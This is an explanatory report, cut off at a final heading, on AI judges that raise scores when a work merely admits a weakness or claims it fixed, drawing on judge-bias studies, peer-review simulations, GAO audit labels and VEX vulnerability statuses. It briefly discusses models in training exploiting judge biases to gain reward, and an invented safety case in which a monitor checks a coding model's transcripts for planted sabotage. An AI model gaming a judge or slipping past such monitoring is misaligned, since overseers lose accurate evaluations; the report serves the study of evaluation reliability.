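# AI judges that credit an acknowledged weakness as if it were fixed

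## AI judges and the error in question

An AI judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a person or a program asks to score, rank or approve a piece of work. The work may be a chatbot's answer, a piece of software, a research paper or an argument that another AI system is safe. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and it spread because human graders are slow and expensive. One of the errors AI judges make is to raise a score because the work admits a weakness, discusses it or declares it dealt with, although the weakness is still there.

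### What a judge receives and what it returns

Most judges work from a single written prompt. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) divide a scoring judge's prompt into a task description, the work being judged, a rubric and, optionally, a reference answer with its score. The rubric lists the criteria the judge must apply. In their template, it describes what earns each score from 1 to 5, and the judge writes feedback followed by a whole number in that range.

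Other rubrics are more like checklists. *GIM* (2026), a test of language models on tasks that mix several kinds of thinking, breaks the ideal answer into small criteria, and the judge marks each one met or unmet, with partial credit. One of its design rules is that the score on one criterion should not depend on any other.

An AI judge can score a work, pick the better of two works, or compare a work with a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists all of these as common formats. Some recent judges, called typed decision models, return only a probability for each permitted answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that an ordinary judge typically costs 37 times as much as one of these models. When a judge writes an assessment, it may name specific flaws in the work, each of which is called a finding. Findings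 and scores are separate outputs, and they do not have to agree.

The score depends heavily on the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs on a test of factual accuracy. All were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, yet the leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long and detailed one. When Li and colleagues added a top-scoring reference answer to the prompt without changing the graded answers, GPT-4o changed 45.5% of its scores on one dataset.

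Asking the same judge twice doesn't help much either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly while strongly favouring answers based on the order in which they appeared. A judge that credits admitted weaknesses as if they were fixed could repeat that error just as consistently.

### Three uses of AI judges

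The first relevant use of AI judges is reviewing research. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a pilot for its 2026 conference in which all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. As Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, a language model assessed each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole job took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

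The AAAI reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, and they did not replace any human reviewer. If such a system gives undue credit for an admitted weakness, the review would play down the flaw or leave it out, since there is no score to raise. The system did lose some findings before the final review in a test by Biswas and colleagues, who planted errors in published papers. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the errors of that type, but only 45% appeared in the final reviews.

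In a newer case, under way in December 2026, every paper submitted to AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, gets an AI review. According to the conference's *Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines*, this review covers only factual correctness, again without a score. Human reviewers write their own reviews first, then receive the AI review and the authors' response to it. The response is a natural place for authors to write that a problem is solved, but people, rather than an AI, weigh it.

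In fully automated research, there may be no person at that point. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, describe a system called ARIS that worked overnight on a draft paper. It ran more than 20 experiments, cut unsupported claims and raised the draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 through rounds of review and revision. New experiments and deleted claims are real improvements, but we can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the rise came from them and how much from friendlier wording. Kong and colleagues also warn that automated reviews can be lenient, and that authors' responses can promise revisions that nobody makes.

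The second use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes answers with a high reward more likely. For a sum or a computer program, an automatic check can often supply the number. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that many language tasks have no single answer that a program can check, so a judge with a rubric has to do it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula:

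reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the judge's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric has two criteria, "the evidence supports the conclusion" with weight 3 and "the text discusses its limitations" with weight 1. A sentence that admits a limitation may earn the second criterion. The judge has then applied the rubric correctly, and getting a different result would require changing the rubric. The judge errs only if the same sentence also raises the score on the first criterion. A trainer who looks at the total may miss this error because different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward, as Yazdani and colleagues observe.

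Training also magnifies the effect of a judge's small biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models in training may learn to exploit these biases instead of improving their answers. Admitting a weakness is an attractive way to do this, since writing one sentence takes far less work than running a new experiment.

The third use is checking the work and safety of AI systems. A judge may read the record of what an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) did and decide whether the agent succeeded or did anything harmful. The AAAI pilot included a small example of AI checking AI, in which a second model checked the finished reviews for offensive language, bias and missing parts, and rated their overall quality. Because it had no access to the papers, it could assess whether a review looked thorough but not whether it was correct.

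A judge that can open files and run commands can check a statement against the facts, which reduces that problem but does not remove it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of judges with tools, reports a case in which an agent had moved a database of 200 rows to a new system. Two judges inspected the result, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false note from a supposed expert, and it failed the agent with a score of 0.70, while the other judge gave 0.99. This is a single example, and the false note lowered the score rather than raising it. Still, the note affected the verdict more than a fact the judge had just checked for itself.

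### An invented example of the error

In an invented case, a company wants to let its coding model, an AI system that writes and changes software, work on all of the company's code. A report argues that this is safe because a second program, the monitor, reads a transcript of everything the model does and raises an alarm at any sabotage. Engineers tested the monitor on 40 transcripts, each containing a planted act of sabotage. All 40 transcripts came from one type of task, fixing small bugs. The monitor caught all 40 acts of sabotage, and the report concludes that the coding model is safe to use throughout the company.

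The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The test covers only bug fixes, but the model will also do other kinds of work, such as changing the login system. Even for bug fixes, forty transcripts are not many, because a monitor that misses 7% of all sabotage has about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect result on a test of that size.

Now suppose that the report exists in three versions:

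- The bare version gives the test and the conclusion and stops there.
- The admitting version adds the sentence "we acknowledge that this sample is narrow".
- The claiming version mentions the narrow sample and adds "we have addressed this".

All three versions draw the same conclusion from the same 40 transcripts, and nobody has run another test for any of them. A judge rates, out of ten, how well the evidence supports the conclusion. It gives the bare version 5, the admitting version 6 and the claiming version 8. These scores are invented, like the rest of the example.

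A soundness score rates whether the conclusion is supported. The sentence in the admitting version is an admission, which states that a weakness exists but does not change it. The point it gains is admission credit. The sentence in the claiming version is a claim of a fix. Such a claim can be true or false, and this one is false. The three points it gains without any evidence of a fix are claim credit. Only a resolution deserves a higher soundness score. A resolution is a change in the evidence, the method, the system or the scope of the conclusion that removes the weakness. Tests on the other types of task could be one.

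The admission gives the judge little reason to award the monitor report an extra point, because the report's conclusion depends on one test, and anyone can read the size and range of that test. Admitting a flaw may deserve some credit in a long paper with dozens of hidden steps, since authors who do so are perhaps more careful, which is weak evidence about the parts a judge cannot check. If the admission in the monitor report should change the score at all, it should lower it, and only when the judge had overlooked the narrow sample until the text mentioned it.

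The claim of a fix is harder to handle because it would matter if true. A judge that receives only the report cannot check whether the engineers ran more tests, but it can see that the report describes none, and a soundness score measures the support the report provides. A judge with access to the test files could count the transcripts.

### How the error differs from other judge biases

Researchers have catalogued a dozen or more biases in AI judges, and some could raise the score similarly for a different reason.

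A judge that prefers length rewards extra words on any subject, so seven words about the weather would help the monitor report as much as the seven-word admission. A judge that prefers a confident tone would mark down the version with the admission, because it is less assertive than the bare version. A preference for the first item shown arises only when a judge compares works, whereas admission credit can occur when the judge scores each version of the report on its own.

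Studies disagree about whether current judges prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011, though they used only one rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference varies by model family. Some judges favoured longer answers, Claude tended to favour shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 judges they tested penalised padding. Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 of these judges' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two models from 2024.

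Confident tone also seems to have little effect on AI judges, at least on factual questions. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, paired wrong answers in assertive language with right answers in hesitant language, and three recent judges still picked the right answer in 92% to 99% of cases. But those questions had known answers, and a judge that knows the answer can ignore the tone. The version that claims a fix is also the more assertive one, so a preference for confident language and credit for the claimed fix could both favour it, and their effects would be hard to separate.

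Wording in general still affects AI judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 react to an emotional tone and to invented citations about as much as earlier judges did.

The most similar bias in the catalogue is what Li and colleagues list as "refinement-aware bias", in which a judge scores an answer differently when it is told that the answer has been revised. The revision in that case may be real, but in the monitor report only the prose has been revised.

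### Honesty is a separate score

If a judge also has to rate how honest a text is, the version that admits the weakness should score higher than the one that doesn't, because it gives readers a true and unflattering fact they would otherwise have to work out themselves. The judge makes an error when it raises the soundness score for that candour too.

Judges seem able to rate such qualities one at a time. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, once overall and once on each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail. When two judges disagreed about which answer was better overall, they still agreed about the separate qualities in 85.9% of comparisons. The judges differed in how much weight they gave each quality, and Gemma-3-27B gave more to empathy than to correctness. Agreement was weakest on some of the qualities closest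 to soundness, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

An overall score therefore combines honesty and soundness in proportions that vary between judges and that readers usually do not know. If the monitor report's overall score rises by a point after the admission, the judge may be giving fair credit for candour or may be treating the weakness as if it were fixed. Readers need a separate soundness score to tell which.

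## What separates admitting a weakness from fixing it

A judge that scores soundness separately has to work out what happened to each weakness. Authors who say they have "dealt with" a weakness can mean several things. A weakness can be in any of nine states, shown here for the monitor report and its 40 bug-fix transcripts.

| State of the weakness | In the monitor report | Soundness score, compared with the bare version |
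|---|---|---|
| Unmentioned | The report says that all 40 transcripts were bug fixes but never calls this a problem | The starting point |
| Admitted | "We acknowledge that this sample is narrow" | Same |
| Explained | "We used bug fixes because those transcripts were ready first" | Same |
| Planned for | "We will test changes to the login system next month" | Same |
| Claimed fixed | "We have addressed this", with no new test | Same |
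| Partly fixed | Engineers add 40 login changes, and the monitor catches 39 acts of sabotage, but other tasks remain untested | Somewhat higher |
| Removed by narrowing the conclusion | The report now vouches for bug fixes only, and the company limits the model to them | Higher |
| Fixed | Engineers test a large sample of every kind of task the model will do, and the monitor does well | Higher |
| Accepted as a remaining risk | The head of security, who has the authority to decide, approves wider use despite the gap | Same |

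Admitting, explaining, planning and claiming add text to the report but no new transcripts. Explaining is the easiest to misjudge. The engineers' reason for choosing bug fixes has no bearing on how the monitor handles other work. But if the report gave grounds for thinking that sabotage is harder to spot in bug fixes than anywhere else, that would support the conclusion, and the judge should weigh it.

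A fix can also lower the score. Suppose the engineers test 40 login changes and the monitor misses 15 acts of sabotage. They have broadened the sample, but the report has less support for its conclusion than before.

Accepting a risk changes what the company may do, but not what the evidence supports. It also requires authority that the report's authors may not have. Similarly, in TrustedOSS, a tool for tracking software vulnerabilities, any developer can mark a vulnerability as fixed, but only a team administrator or someone more senior can suppress it.

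Authors discuss a weakness more readily than they do new work to address it. In *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021), authors changed their manuscripts in response to 97.3% of 37 requests to discuss limitations, but only 37.2% of 43 requests for additional or alternative analyses. Some of the requested analyses may have been unnecessary, and authors usually gave reasons for declining them. Even so, a reviewer who asks for a discussion of a weakness will probably get one, and the study itself may stay as it was.

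Kong and colleagues cite an audit of ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, which found that authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper while answering their reviewers. About a quarter of these commitments were unfulfilled in the final versions, and missing experiments were among the most common failures. A promise to fix a weakness is therefore fairly good evidence about a future version of a paper, but it adds no support to the current version.

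An admission made in review can later disappear. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) examined 25 review histories of papers that had drawn ethical criticism. Authors often replied at length and conceded some points, but the papers they resubmitted had revised prose and did not include those concessions. One author accepted several concerns as "fair points" but still described the central criticism as "really about my presentation".

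### The same-evidence, same-conclusion test

If two versions of a work rest on the same evidence and draw the same conclusion, their soundness scores should not differ, whatever else the text says. In symbols, let E be the evidence, C the conclusion and T everything else in the text. A judge's soundness score S should then satisfy

S(E, C, T₁) = S(E, C, T₂)

for any two texts T₁ and T₂, apart from random variation between runs. If T₁ differs only by an admission or an unsupported claim of a fix, any excess on the left is admission credit or claim credit.

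Evidence here means anything that could support the conclusion, including the data, the method, the system itself and the reasoning that connects them. The conclusion includes its scope, its stated confidence and any recommended action. A report that changes "safe" to "probably safe" has changed its conclusion, so the test no longer requires equal scores.

A judge can pass this test and still be useless, for example by giving every report 8 out of 10. A judge also fails if it marks a report down for admitting the weakness. If developers used that judge in training, their models could learn not to mention flaws.

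Invented results complicate the distinction between admitting a weakness and fixing it. Suppose the report includes a claim that engineers have since tested 200 login changes and that the monitor caught 197 acts of sabotage, but no such test took place. A judge that sees only the report has some reason to accept this result, because it is specific. The judge's mistake comes from fabricated data, and only access to the test files would help.

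### Hard cases

Narrowing an overclaim is a real fix, even without new evidence. Suppose the monitor report now concludes only that the monitor catches at least 90% of planted sabotage in bug fixes. A monitor that caught less than 90% would have less than a 1.5% chance of catching all 40 acts in the existing test, so the test supports this conclusion quite well, provided that the transcripts resemble the company's other bug fixes. The soundness score should rise considerably. The narrower report is less useful to a company that wants to use the model everywhere, but a score for importance should reflect that.

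Narrowing a claim fixes a weakness only if the decision is based on the narrower claim. Authors can write in a limitations section that their results apply only to bug fixes and still say in the summary that the model is safe to use throughout the company. A judge should score the broader claim, because the company is likely to act on it.

In a purely conceptual argument, a reply in words can be the fix. Imagine that the company runs two monitors and that each misses 7% of sabotage. The report argues that the pair will miss only about 0.5%, since 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, and that this is well below the company's limit of 10%. A critic objects that the calculation assumes the monitors fail independently, when both may miss the same tricky cases. The authors could respond in three ways:

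- "We acknowledge that the failures may overlap."
- "We have considered this objection, and it does not affect our conclusion."
- "Even if the failures overlap completely, the pair misses no more than 7%, which is still below the limit."

The last reply resolves the objection to the conclusion about the 10% limit. Nobody has collected any data, but the argument contains a new step that a reader can check, and the conclusion no longer depends on the doubtful assumption. (The figure of 0.5% still depends on it, so the authors should drop it.) The second reply happens to be true, but it gives the reader no reason to believe it. A judge of conceptual work therefore has to check whether a reply adds a premise or an inference, and whether the objection still succeeds against the expanded argument, instead of ignoring replies altogether.

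Some admissions reveal a fact that the judge did not have. Suppose the bare version states only that engineers tested the monitor on 40 transcripts, and the admitting version adds that all 40 were bug fixes. The versions now contain different evidence, so their scores may differ, and the admitting version should usually score lower. This penalizes authors for disclosing a problem they could have hidden. A separate honesty score can reward the disclosure. The judge can also be suspicious of the bare version for omitting which tasks the test covered, since readers need that information.

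Admitting a weakness should occasionally raise the score. If a report leaves out its sample size, a judge may assume something very small, such as ten transcripts. An admission that there were "only 40" then justifies a higher score, because the judge has learned a fact that supports the conclusion. The increase would be just as justified if the authors had stated the number without apologising for it.

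### What candour can tell a judge

An admission may still be weak evidence that the author took care over the parts of the work a judge can't see. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new information, shows how strong that evidence is.

In an invented example, half of all authors are careful, and 80% of careful authors admit a narrow sample, compared with 40% of careless ones. The probability that an author is careful is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%, after an admission and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, after silence. If the hidden work, such as the labelling of the transcripts, is sound 90% of the time when the author is careful and 60% of the time otherwise, it has an 80% chance of being sound after an admission and a 67.5% chance after silence.

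That is a substantial difference, but the conclusion also depends on the test that everyone can see. Suppose that, even with flawless hidden work, there is only a 10% chance that 40 bug fixes are enough to support a conclusion about the whole company. Multiplying that by each author's chance of flawless hidden work gives 8% for the candid author and 6.75% for the silent one. If the judge turned these percentages directly into a score out of ten, candour would add about an eighth of a point, or nothing if the visible weakness were fatal, whereas the judge in the monitor example added a full point.

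The same-evidence, same-conclusion test therefore holds exactly for a score that rates the support a work presents. A judge asked how likely the conclusion is to be true may let candour change its answer slightly, but only because there is work it cannot inspect.

Even this small credit is justified only if careless authors admit weaknesses less often than careful ones. If careless authors also admit a narrow sample 80% of the time, the admission is no evidence of care. Once they learn that judges reward admissions, careless authors have good reason to admit weaknesses as often as careful ones do. Admissions are already uninformative when a language model ends every report with a paragraph on limitations, whatever the quality of the work.

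American courts apply similar reasoning to hearsay, testimony about what someone said outside court. They normally exclude it but make an exception for statements that could get the speaker into serious trouble, because reasonable people rarely say such things unless they believe them. The U.S. Supreme Court limited that exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who confessed to transporting it but said it belonged to Williamson. When Harris refused to testify, a federal agent repeated his whole account at Williamson's trial.

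The Court held that the exception covers only the statements that incriminate the speaker, not other things the speaker says alongside them. It observed that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie. Harris had admitted that parts of an earlier story, including a supplier and a delivery to a dumpster, were false. Three justices favoured a broader reading that would allow more of the surrounding account as evidence. Four others wanted to exclude Harris's entire account, partly because he had been caught with the drugs in the car and had little to lose by confessing.

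The case was about which statements a jury may hear, so it applies only loosely to a judge that scores reports. But the claiming version of the monitor report has the same structure. It puts a damaging statement ("this sample is narrow") next to a favourable one ("we have addressed this"), and the first gives little reason to believe the second. The four justices' point also applies, because authors lose very little by admitting a weakness that any reader can see. The Court went further and wrote that an incriminating statement says "nothing at all" about the reliability of the statements around it. That is too strong under the Bayesian argument, because candour can be weak evidence of general care, but it is close to right when the speaker has something to gain.

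### How auditors separate agreement from completion

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its recommendations often ask an agency to repair a weakness. Agencies may agree with a recommendation long before they act on it. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) uses four labels for recommendations to agencies:

- "Closed – implemented" means that the agency has completed all the actions, or has done enough to meet the recommendation's intent.
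- "Open – partially addressed" means that the agency has completed some of the work.
- "Open – not addressed" covers agencies that have done nothing and also those whose actions are planned or underway but not complete.
- "Closed – no longer valid" means that circumstances have changed and the recommendation no longer applies.

A plan to test login changes next month would therefore leave the monitor report at "not addressed", even if the engineers had already started.

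Before GAO labels a recommendation "implemented", staff must verify and document the actions that an agency reports, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report 2025*. They may interview officials, obtain documents, look in the agency's databases or ask its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog. A senior executive and GAO's quality office then review every recommendation that staff report as implemented. The rules don't require a particular kind of proof, and because staff may use interviews, some decisions may still depend partly on the agency's own account.

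In March 2026, GAO was tracking 2,148 recommendations and suggestions for Congress in its work on duplication and cost savings, of which 72% were implemented. Including the partly addressed ones raises the figure to 77%, which is the one in the report's summary. For Congress, "partially addressed" can mean that a bill has passed a single committee, which doesn't change the law. If the bill dies and nobody reintroduces it in the next Congress, GAO can move the item back to "not addressed".

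"Closed" can mislead without the second half of the label, which shows whether the recommendation was implemented. Of the 3,099 recommendations to the Department of Defense that GAO (2009) reviewed, it had closed 380 without implementation, either because the department did not intend to act or because the recommendation no longer applied. "Resolved" is even more confusing. On Ukraine Oversight's *Recommendations Tracker*, a website for the work of US inspectors general, a recommendation is "open and resolved" when the agency has agreed to act but has not finished. An AI judge that read "resolved" in its everyday sense would treat an agreement to act as a completed fix.

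### Status labels for software vulnerabilities

Software companies face a similar problem when someone discovers a vulnerability in a component that many products share. Customers want to know whether each product is at risk. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a way for a supplier or a third party to answer in a form that computers can read. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a description of the necessary parts, written by experts from across the field, which states that it is not official CISA policy. Under CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), every statement must carry one of four labels:

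| Label | Meaning | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | The vulnerability affects the product | A statement that should describe how to remove or reduce the problem |
| Not affected | The vulnerability does not affect the product, so no remedy is necessary | One of five standard justifications, or a written explanation |
| Fixed | The product contains a fix | Nothing further |
| Under investigation | The author has not reached a final answer | Nothing further, but the label should change when the investigation ends |

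The five justifications for "not affected" are that the product doesn't contain the vulnerable component, that it contains the component without the vulnerable code, that it never runs that code, that an attacker can't control the code, and that built-in protections already block every known attack. In several of these cases the flaw still exists but can't do any harm in this product. Similarly, if the company let its coding model do nothing but fix bugs, the missing tests on login changes in the monitor report would no longer matter.

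VEX also assigns no status by default, so a product that a VEX document doesn't mention could be safe or unsafe. Similarly, a report that mentions no weakness may still have one.

"Fixed" is the label a careless reader would trust most, but it requires no supporting evidence. In the terms used for AI judges, it is a claim of a fix. CycloneDX, a format that can carry VEX information, offers a stronger option. Documentation from Checkmarx, a software security company, distinguishes "resolved" from "resolved with pedigree", which requires a verifiable history of the code changes or a line-by-line comparison. A reader still has to inspect that record, because Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) provides no mechanism for enforcing accuracy.

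OpenSSF's *Signal in the Noise* (2026), based on interviews with large software producers and other specialists, found that many companies decide whether to trust a VEX file by where it is hosted, without cryptographic proof of who wrote it. It also warns against using VEX to ignore problems.

Scientific reviewing has at least one format that records agreement and action separately. In *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022), the editors of a special issue had authors mark whether they agreed with each criticism and whether they had addressed it, in both cases fully, partly or not at all. Each answer also linked to the updated version, so a reader could check what had changed. The admitting version of the monitor report would be marked "agrees" and "not addressed". The claiming version would be marked "agrees" and "addressed", but its link would lead to the same 40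 transcripts.

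## How caveats, limitation sections and revisions change scores

Most AI judges receive only the text of a work, with no record of what its authors actually changed. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to learn how a caveat or a rewritten paragraph affects the score. They have tested caveats mainly in chatbot answers and job interviews, and revisions mainly in research papers that an AI reviewer scored before and after rewriting.

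### Caveats in chatbot answers

The 87 qualities in *JudgeProfile* include "acknowledgment of limitations" and "hedging" (tentative wording such as "perhaps" or "it seems"). For each quality, Cao and colleagues asked the judge twice which of two answers had more of it, swapping the order of the answers the second time. They kept a result only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

They then tried a crude rule for each quality, which always picks the answer with more of it. The rule's accuracy is how often its pick matched the dataset's verdict, and the published figure is the median across the judges. Guessing would give 50%, and a quality's "strength" is the distance from 50%, written as a fraction.

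| Quality | Accuracy | Strength | Share of pairs with a stable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correctness | 78.8% | 0.288 | 34.9% |
| Calibration | 75.2% | 0.252 | 37.7% |
| Confidence | 65.2% | 0.152 | 47.2% |
| Acknowledgment of limitations | 58.5% | 0.085 | 27.0% |
| Uncertainty expression | 55.7% | 0.057 | 32.2% |
| Hedging | 54.3% | 0.043 | 35.1% |

The answer that admits more limitations is preferred slightly more than half the time, and hedging makes hardly any difference. Calibration, roughly how well an answer's confidence matches how sure it should be, predicts preference far better, so a caveat in the right place seems to help much more than caveats in general.

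These verdicts are not the judges' own, though. Nine of the 17 datasets contain human preferences, six use a benchmark's criteria and two use preferences from AI models. The table therefore mostly describes what people and benchmark designers like. To study the judges' own choices, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula to each judge:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is 1 if the judge finds more of that quality in answer A, −1 if it finds more in answer B and 0 if it gave no stable reading. Each w is the weight of that quality in the judge's choices, b is a general leaning towards A, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Cao and colleagues scaled the weights so that their average size was 1 for every judge. Acknowledgment of limitations has a weight of 1.04 (23rd of the 87 qualities), hedging has 0.57 (70th) and final answer correctness has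 3.94.

Admitting limitations matters about as much to these judges as other qualities do on average. But the published weights don't show whether judges reward or punish such admissions, because either would raise the weight. The judges do notice admissions. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed in 92.9% of comparisons about which answer admitted more limitations.

None of these figures isolates the effect of admitting a weakness, because the two answers in a pair differ in many other ways. A writer who mentions a limitation may also have checked the facts. If careful answers tend to win and to contain caveats, the presence of a caveat would predict the winner with above 50% accuracy even if nobody gave credit for the caveat itself.

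### Hesitant wording in job interviews

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote good answers to 100 interview questions, had GPT-4o add hedges such as "I think" and "sort of", and checked by hand that the meaning hadn't changed. Seven language models then acted as interviewers, each rating ten answers per interview on a five-point scale and deciding whether the candidate should advance.

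Every model scored the hedged answers lower than the confident ones. Hedged answers averaged 2.610, about 20% below the confident answers' 3.276. The abstract's figure of 25.6% is close to the gap divided by the lower score. The models also rejected hedging candidates more often, or advanced them with reservations.

The models' stated reasons did not make the cause obvious, because they cited a lack of detail in 60 of 66 interviews with hedged answers and in 53 of 66 with confident ones. Kharchenko and colleagues conclude that the style must have made the difference, since the level of detail was much the same.

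Marking down a candidate's interview answer for hedging is the opposite of admission credit, but it would still fail the same-evidence, same-conclusion test. However, an interviewer may have good reason to care how a candidate talks, and "I think" scattered through an answer suggests general doubt about what the candidate knows. An admission such as "We acknowledge that this sample is narrow" names one weakness and can sound quite confident.

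Newer judges may also be less sensitive to hesitation, since those tested by Yin and colleagues nearly always preferred a hesitant right answer to an assertive wrong one. But a judge could have that preference and still penalize hesitation, for example by deducting half a point for it and more for being wrong. A better test would have current judges score equally good hesitant and assertive answers one at a time.

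In research papers, a caveat may also give the reviewer criticisms to make. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *Are We There Yet?* that AI reviews overlapped 4.5 times as much as human reviews did with the limitations that authors had disclosed.

### What AI reviewers do with a revised paper

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference over several rounds of submission. (This is not the Li team that studied scoring bias.) They took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had an AI system write papers on the same topics for comparison. The AI system predicted its results instead of running experiments, and the team limited the predicted improvements to the size of those in the matching human paper.

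One language model played every role in the review. It first scored the paper from 1 to 10 as three separate reviewers. It then replied as the authors, scored the paper again as each reviewer and gave a final score as the area chair, who oversees the reviewers. The paper was accepted if these seven scores averaged at least 6. The main simulation used GPT-5.5, and the team repeated the comparisons with two other models. GPT-5.5 matched the real decision for 80% of the papers in a test set of 50 accepted and 50 rejected ICLR papers.

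Rejected papers went to another model, which rewrote the text in response to the reviews and resubmitted it, for up to six rounds in total. For the human papers, Li and colleagues revised only those that all three reviewer models had scored below 6 and whose source files they could find. The average score rose in every comparison:

| Reviewer model | Papers written by | Before revision | After revision | Rise | Distance below the average of all such papers |
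|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | People | 4.992 | 5.294 | 0.302 | 0.445 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | People | 5.207 | 5.471 | 0.264 | 0.480 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | People | 5.771 | 6.036 | 0.265 | None (0.118 above) |
| GPT-5.5 | AI | 5.373 | 5.799 | 0.426 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI | 5.725 | 6.000 | 0.275 | 0.135 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | AI | 5.649 | 5.921 | 0.272 | 0.141 |

The last column, which comes from comparing these scores with the first-round averages, helps to show how much of the rise could be luck.

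### Would the scores have risen anyway?

A paper can get a low score because it is weak or because the reviewer was unusually harsh on that run. The harshness usually doesn't repeat. If a team selects papers for their low scores and has them reviewed again, the average will tend to rise even if nobody has changed a word. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and its expected size follows from a simple formula:

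expected second score = group average + r × (first score − group average)

r measures how well two scores for the same paper agree, from 0 for pure luck to 1 for perfect agreement. The human papers reviewed by GPT-5.5 averaged 5.437 as a group, and the selected papers averaged 4.992. If r were 0.7, a made-up value, the selected papers would average about 5.13 on a second review even without any revision. Luck would account for 0.13 of the 0.30 rise.

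Sending some unrevised papers through a second review would measure this directly, but Li and colleagues report no such control. Even if r were 0, the second score would only return to the group average, so luck should add no more than the distance in the last column. The rise is larger than that distance in four of the six rows. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although the margin is only 0.03 for AI papers reviewed by GPT-5.5.

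A more serious alternative explanation is that rewriting alone raises scores. In a separate test, Li and colleagues had a language model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content, including the results. With 40% of the polishing done, the average score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94. That gain of 0.25 is almost as large as the 0.26 to 0.30 that human papers gained from full revision. A model also wrote those revisions, so most of the gain from revision may have come from the model's prose rather than from addressing weaknesses.

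AI reviewers seem to like AI prose in general. In the first round, all three reviewer models scored the AI papers higher than the human ones, by 0.14 to 0.33 points on average. Li and colleagues showed annotators the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead, without revealing who had written each paper. The annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%.

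Better presentation can raise scores by much more than this. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 while the evidence stayed the same. The reviewers could mistake the appearance of addressing a limitation for resolving it.

### Which criticisms had the revisions addressed?

Li and colleagues also checked 22 pairs of original and revised papers by hand. GPT-5 first separated the criticisms that appeared in the reviews of both versions from those that appeared only in the review of the original. Two annotators then judged whether the revision had addressed the criticisms that disappeared.

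There were 230 of these. The team set aside 56 that rewriting could not address, such as requests for a new baseline (another method to compare against). The revisions addressed 81 of the remaining 174, or 46.6%. Including the 56 lowers the share to 35.2%.

Li and colleagues regard this result as consistent with the higher scores. But it also means that 149 criticisms the revision had not addressed, including all 56 that called for new work, were missing from the second review. If the reviewer took these weaknesses to be fixed, that would be close to the error this report covers. It may instead have written about other things the second time, since AI reviews of the same paper vary from run to run. A second review of the unrevised papers would show how many criticisms disappear without any revision.

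A clearer case is the simulated review of a paper on the fairness of language models that make predictions from tables of data. The three reviewers first gave it 6, 4 and 5. The simulated authors agreed with much of the criticism and promised new analyses, more datasets and better methods, many of them in future work. The second scores were 6, 5 and 5. The reviewer who went from 4 to 5 wrote that the reply "does not fully address the core limitations of the current paper" and described the change as a reduction in the rating.

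In the terms used for the monitor report, these weaknesses had moved from unmentioned to admitted and planned for, which should not affect a soundness score. One reviewer raised its score anyway, and two did not. We can't estimate from a single paper how often this happens. The scores were also overall ratings, so they could include some credit for a cooperative reply.

### Papers about limitations and risks

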